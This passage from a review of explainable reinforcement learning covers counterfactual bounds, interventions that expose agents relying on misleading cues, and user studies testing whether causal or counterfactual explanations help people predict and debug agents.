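Both models predict success half of the time, whether under do(A = 0) or do(A = 1). Suppose the agent chose A = 1 and failed. In the first model, U must have been 0, so the agent would have failed with A = 0 too. In the second, U must have been 1, so the agent would have succeeded with A = 0. No experiment can distinguish the models, because each attempt shows the result of only one action.

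The clinic's data allow a narrower range of answers. Of every 100 mild cases, 90 recover with treatment and 70 without. For an untreated patient who did not recover, the clinic's equations gave a two-thirds chance that treatment would have helped, which is the lowest chance consistent with these recovery rates. Without treatment, 30 patients would fail to recover, and with it, 10 would. If those 10 are all among the 30, treatment would have saved 20 of the 30, or two thirds. If none of them are, it would have saved all 30.

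The lower figure is correct if treatment never harms anyone. This assumption is an example of *monotonicity*, which determines the answer when there are two actions and two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that it cannot be tested with data. They extend it to problems with more than two outcomes through a condition called *counterfactual stability*, which allows the outcome to change only if some other outcome has become more likely relative to the one that occurred. The Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It adds random noise to a score based on each outcome's probability, then selects the outcome with the highest total. Oberst and Sontag suggest using the model to find the patient records where a learned policy would probably have changed the outcome most, so that doctors can review them.

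Many later methods assume a Gumbel-max model. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) instead calculate bounds that cover many causal models and allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. They then look for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would guarantee a given expected reward. In one grid world, an agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would not have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time.

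Lally and colleagues compared policies by their worst expected reward under any of the causal models. In this grid world, their method averaged 283 and the Gumbel-max method 227. In Frozen Lake, another grid world, the scores were 34.6 and −4.8. The Gumbel-max method also often underestimated how many actions had to change. The comparison favours the new method, which is designed to maximise the worst case, but it does show that relying on one assumed model can be risky. The new method also needs assumptions, namely counterfactual stability and a form of monotonicity. Without these, the bounds tend to be very wide or even run from 0 to 1, which makes them uninformative.

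### Experimenting on the agent

All these counterfactuals concern what the environment would have done, but a "counterfactual explanation" can also describe a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such explanations to agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

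Questions about an agent's choices are easier to answer if the analyst can run the agent in a simulator. The random numbers come from a known seed, so the analyst does not have to infer the noise. She can return to an earlier moment, change one thing and let the agent continue. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used this method to analyse agents in six small grid worlds. They treated each agent as a black box and drew a causal graph of its behaviour, with variables such as the type of floor, the position of the reward and the path the agent took.

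In one test, an agent had to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a maze. During training, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. A second agent trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents nearly always found the pill in the original mazes. The analysts then chose the pill's position at random without changing the floor. The first agent found it only about half the time, as we would expect if it had been following the floor.

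The table compares three of the tests. If a test had a left and a right version, the table gives the results for one of them.

| Intervention | Agent | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pill's position at random | Trained with matching floor and pill | 99.6% | 53.6% |
| | Trained on all combinations | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Pushing the agent to the opposite wall | No internal memory | 99.0% | 10.7% |
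| | Internal memory | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Moving the reward to the north of a room | Trained with rewards in the south | 96.5% | 23.0% |
| | Trained with rewards anywhere | 98.8% | 98.5% |

In the second test, the agents saw a cue at the start of a corridor for which way to turn at the end. The agent without memory solved this by walking along a different wall for each cue, much as agents in the Frozen T-Maze used their location in place of a signal. Its success in ordinary runs would have suggested that it could remember the cue.

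Two agents can also succeed equally often for different reasons. In another test, the reward was behind a door that was sometimes locked. One agent always fetched the key first. The other fetched it almost every time the door was closed, but only about half the time when it was open. Both usually got the reward, so the analysts had to open and close the door themselves to find out which agent took into account whether it was open.

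An analyst who has only a recording of an agent's behaviour needs background knowledge to infer what the agent would have done in a different situation. Déletang and colleagues considered an agent that took a red reward in one room when it could have taken a green one. They asked which it would have taken if the door to an identical second room had been open instead. They assumed that every agent prefers either red or green, whichever room it is in, and calculated a 99.2% chance that this one would still have taken red. If some agents had different preferences in different rooms, the same recording would support a much weaker conclusion.

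What the analyst changes also matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines saliency maps, which show how much an agent's output changes when the analyst blurs or covers parts of the screen. Blurring or covering them can produce images that the game would never display. The researchers found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps, only three of which had more direct experimental support.

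A popular claim is that agents playing Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The saliency map for one agent highlighted a gap. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall in the game itself, the map did not highlight the new gap in the same way. This shows that the map was poor evidence for the claim, although the experiment did not directly measure where the agent aims.

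Experiments on an agent's surroundings show what it responds to, but not how its network produces the response. Déletang and colleagues say the method takes a lot of work because a person has to think of the right hypothesis. The floor was easy to suspect in an almost empty maze, but a misleading cue in a realistic environment could be much harder to spot.

### Searching for misleading features

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) partly automates the search. It first looks for critical states, meaning those with a higher value than any state the agent can reach in one step. These are usually moments when the agent is about to earn a large reward. In each critical state, it sets one feature at a time to a new value and keeps the changes that lead to unfamiliar situations. With the paper's settings, a situation is unfamiliar if it occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience.

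If an agent does poorly after such a change, it may have relied on a misleading feature, or the change may have made the task impossible. To distinguish these cases, ReCCoVER trains a second network that can act on different subsets of the features, as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation learning. It flags a state if the original agent fails but a policy that doesn't use a certain feature succeeds in the same situation.

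The researchers tested ReCCoVER on a simulated taxi that had to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations. They added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, and scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description. ReCCoVER identified 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each destination, all when the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged no pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. After the researchers retrained the agent to use the destination when carrying a passenger, ReCCoVER flagged no states.

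In a traffic task, the agent had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic lights. ReCCoVER flagged the situation where the light is red but the car in front drives on. The agent needs information about that car's movements in other situations to avoid a collision, so the researchers retrained it to ignore them only at a red light, and the problem disappeared. However, the car in front sometimes broke the rules in the retraining environment, so the more varied experience may have contributed to the improvement.

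In both tasks, the researchers had planted the misleading habit and knew what to look for. They considered only four of the 32 possible subsets of features in the taxi task and three of 64 in the traffic task. A person still had to examine the flagged situations and decide where the agent should use different features. The program checks only states to which the agent assigns a high value, so it could miss a bad habit that matters in other states. Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory and say that it needs more automation and better scaling before anyone can use it beyond simple test environments.

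## Do causal explanations help people understand and correct agents?

An explanation of an agent is useful only if people can learn something from it, but researchers rarely test this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

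### What to measure

The most informative tests of an explanation have a right answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests asking people to predict an agent's next action, identify its goal, or work out what would have to change for it to act differently. After a failure, researchers can also ask people what caused it and how to prevent it. The next action is easy to score but can be easy to guess, and a single action may reveal little about an agent that takes thousands to reach its goal. The tests also work only if the explanation doesn't give away the answer.

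Many studies instead ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent, but neither rating shows that they understand the agent. "The agent follows the ball" is a satisfying explanation of good play in Pong, but the agents that Delfosse and colleagues examined depended on seeing the opponent. A good explanation of a bad agent should even reduce trust, for example by showing the clinic's staff that a program chooses treatments by the colour of the waiting room.

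Towers and colleagues measured how far ratings can differ from performance. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to identify each agent's goal. Someone guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time.

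| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but their answers based on the sentences were little better than chance. When they were "very confident" about one of these answers, they were right only 21% of the time. None of these explanations came from a causal model, but there is no obvious reason why ratings of causal explanations should be more reliable.

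### Predicting what the agent will do

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models, which trace a causal chain from an action to its rewards, on 120 people in four equal groups. All watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group got no explanations. Another read explanations that named the relevant variable an action was likely to increase, an older type of explanation that doesn't use a causal model. The other two groups read explanations from the causal model and saw part of its graph, either in an abstract version or in a detailed one that included the game's smallest actions.

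Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16 and a person who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. In the table, a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of explanation were equally good. (The paper's text swaps the two values for the abstract version, so these come from its table.)

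| Explanation | Average score | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | – |

At the 0.05 level, only the abstract causal explanations did significantly better than the two baselines. They did not differ significantly from the detailed causal explanations, so the study does not show that simpler ones are better. The benefit was moderate: if "I don't know" counts as wrong, people given abstract causal explanations predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, compared with 4.5 for those given relevant variables and 4.2 for those given no explanation.

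People also rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. Although their predictions were better, they did not rate their understanding of the agent significantly higher. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that this agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

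The causal explanations also linked each action to the agent's goal of destroying enemy units and buildings, while the relevant-variable explanations mentioned only an action's likely effect on one variable. Knowing the goal, which has little to do with causal structure, may be enough to improve someone's predictions.

For a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched the same kind of agent and wrote their own explanations of its behaviour. They often mentioned what the agent would do later, such as training soldiers once it had barracks. Action influence models leave out these later actions. People also used causal language even when they had read non-causal explanations or none at all. They evidently supply causes themselves, which makes it harder to create a non-causal comparison group.

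In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) compared two types of counterfactual explanation. In a small grid world, an agent had to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls could block its way. Participants saw what the agent did in ten situations, along with similar situations in which it would supposedly have chopped down an obstacle or fired instead. One group saw alternatives from RACCER, which searches for situations the agent could easily reach. The other saw alternatives from GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to alter the original situation. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations.

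Among the 121 people who passed the attention checks, the RACCER group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (one-sided p = 0.0185). Errors in GANterfactual-RL's explanations may account for much of this gap. In the study's automatic tests, the agent took the stated action in all of RACCER's alternative situations but in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's.

Better predictions did not lead to a better understanding of the agents' goals. Each participant saw two agents, one that avoided costly actions and one that finished quickly whatever the cost, and then chose an agent for a person who cared about either cost or speed. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant.

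Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL, which learns a graph of strategic features from recorded games, with eight people who had long experience of strategy games. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS, with and without a local causal graph. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output (the paper's appendix mentions only the earlier states). They answered eight out of eight correctly with the graph and four out of eight without it.

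The study was too small for a statistical comparison, and Zhang and colleagues call its evidence exploratory. Participants may also have been able to read some answers off the graph. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A participant might have answered it by finding the arrow leading from enemy heavy units, without understanding anything about the agent.

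The experts gave the local graphs average ratings of 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust, but the researchers report no ratings of the alternative. A pair of arrows running both ways between heavy and ranged units confused one expert, who accepted them as a trade-off after the experimenter explained them. The global graphs showed that such arrows can depend on the threshold, so the explanation may not have been reliable.

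Explanations can help people predict an agent's behaviour without using a causal graph. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains an agent's behaviour by describing how different rewards influenced it, and reports that these explanations helped non-experts understand the agent and predict what it would do.

### Finding the cause of a failure and fixing it

The largest benefit came from a trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), in which people had to find out why a robot had failed. The researchers built a game in which the robot makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They trained it in a world that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that it failed. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group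 also saw, with each snapshot, an image of what the world would have had to look like for the robot to choose the right action. These images came from a "reverse" world model, which predicts an earlier state from a later one and the action between them.

Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

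| Change to the robot's world | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03 | 3.03 |
| Essential object moved | 86.49 | 33.33 |
| Essential object blocked | 62.16 | 27.27 |
| Essential object removed | 83.78 | 42.42 |
| All four | 64.86 | 26.52 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The explanation group also found the task less mentally demanding and took about as long per failure (3.6 minutes versus 3.7).

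The method is causal in that it shows a change to the world that would have changed the robot's choice, but it uses no causal graph. It may have worked simply because participants could find the change by comparing two pictures. The robot had encountered only one version of its world, so the generated images probably resembled that version. The control group had no picture of the original world and might have done just as well with one.

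Counterfactual explanations did not help when people had to find a remedy as well as a cause. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, showed 60 non-experts simulated motorway crashes. The ACTER algorithm replays the moments before a crash, with the other cars behaving as before, and searches for a slightly different series of actions that would have avoided it. One group was told which earlier action the car should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other was told only which action. After ten examples, both groups saw nine new crashes without explanations.

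| Result | Full counterfactual explanation | Same explanation without the alternative action |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Neither difference was significant. But people who had seen the full explanations rated them significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported significantly more confidence in their understanding of the car. Gajcin and Dusparic find this worrying, because people may use a system confidently without understanding it. They note that earlier research on counterfactual explanations outside reinforcement learning also found false confidence.

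The explanations themselves were correct. In automatic tests, ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, and it kept only alternatives that worked in the simulator. An explanation can therefore be correct about one crash without teaching people how to prevent the next. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either version was better than no explanation.

### What people prefer

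In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) avoid one weakness of action influence models by building a causal model of the agent's own decision process. To explain why a car changed lanes, for example, their method alters variables such as the car's position and checks whether the car's policy would then have chosen a different action.

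In one study, 189 people watched three clips of simulated driving and ranked seven explanations of each. Four came from the causal method and three from older methods, all in the form "The car did this because...". When two explanations dealt with the same kind of information, such as the car's situation or its rewards, people preferred the causal one. However, they preferred a non-causal explanation of the car's situation to causal explanations based on rewards or on the probabilities of different outcomes. Their preferences therefore depended on the content of an explanation as well as the method that produced it.

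The explanations also differed in how much detail they gave. In the paper's example, the non-causal explanation for moving to the right lane is that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation adds that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Anyone would probably prefer the second, whatever method produced it. The researchers did not test whether the explanations people preferred helped them understand the car.

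*From Facts to Foils* (2025) reports a direct comparison of causal and counterfactual explanations, but its 17 participants said only which kind they preferred. The explanations were about smart environments, not reinforcement learning agents.

Trust is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. In Singh and colleagues' trial, people who saw the generated images reported significantly more trust, although the robot had failed at every task they had watched.

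### Why the results differ

One possible reason is the length of the causal chain. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that their driving task was too complex because people had to connect several states and actions with a crash. RACCER's participants had to consider only one situation at a time, and the coffee robot's images each showed a single moment. The StarCraft explanations covered longer chains but left out the middle links. ACTER also didn't explain what about the traffic made another action better, so participants had to work out a general rule from ten examples.

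The choice of variables may matter as much as the arrows between them. Madumal and colleagues drew the StarCraft graph by hand, and experts chose the features for CausalXRL. Variables such as "supply depots" and "army units" show people what matters in the game. A list of the same variables without arrows might have given people some of the benefit, but neither study tested such a list.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation. It fits the ACTER study, whose participants were non-experts, and the CausalXRL study, whose participants were experts. But the coffee trial was also designed for non-experts, and they benefited greatly. In the StarCraft study, people's experience of the game did not correlate significantly with their scores. Gajcin and Dusparic still want to test whether counterfactuals help people who know reinforcement learning to debug agents.

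The choice of baseline probably explains more of the difference between the studies' results. The coffee robot's images raised accuracy by 38 percentage points compared with no explanation, whereas the ACTER study found no benefit over the same explanation with one piece of information missing. The StarCraft study shows the same pattern within a single experiment, where abstract causal explanations had an advantage of 2.4 points over no explanation and 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8) over relevant variables.

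None of these studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, compares a causal explanation with an equally detailed non-causal one. In StarCraft, a causal explanation might be that the agent builds depots because they allow a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy. The non-causal version would be that when the agent builds depots, it usually has a larger army later and destroys more of the enemy. If people predicted equally well with both, the benefit would come from the facts rather than the causal form. A third group could read an equally fluent explanation with some of the causal arrows reversed, to test whether people notice.

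Researchers have also not yet tested whether causal explanations help people correct agents in practice. Participants in the ACTER study only had to name a better action for a crash that had already happened, and Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could use the images to make the robot succeed. A direct test would let participants change an agent's training or surroundings and then measure whether the agent performed better.
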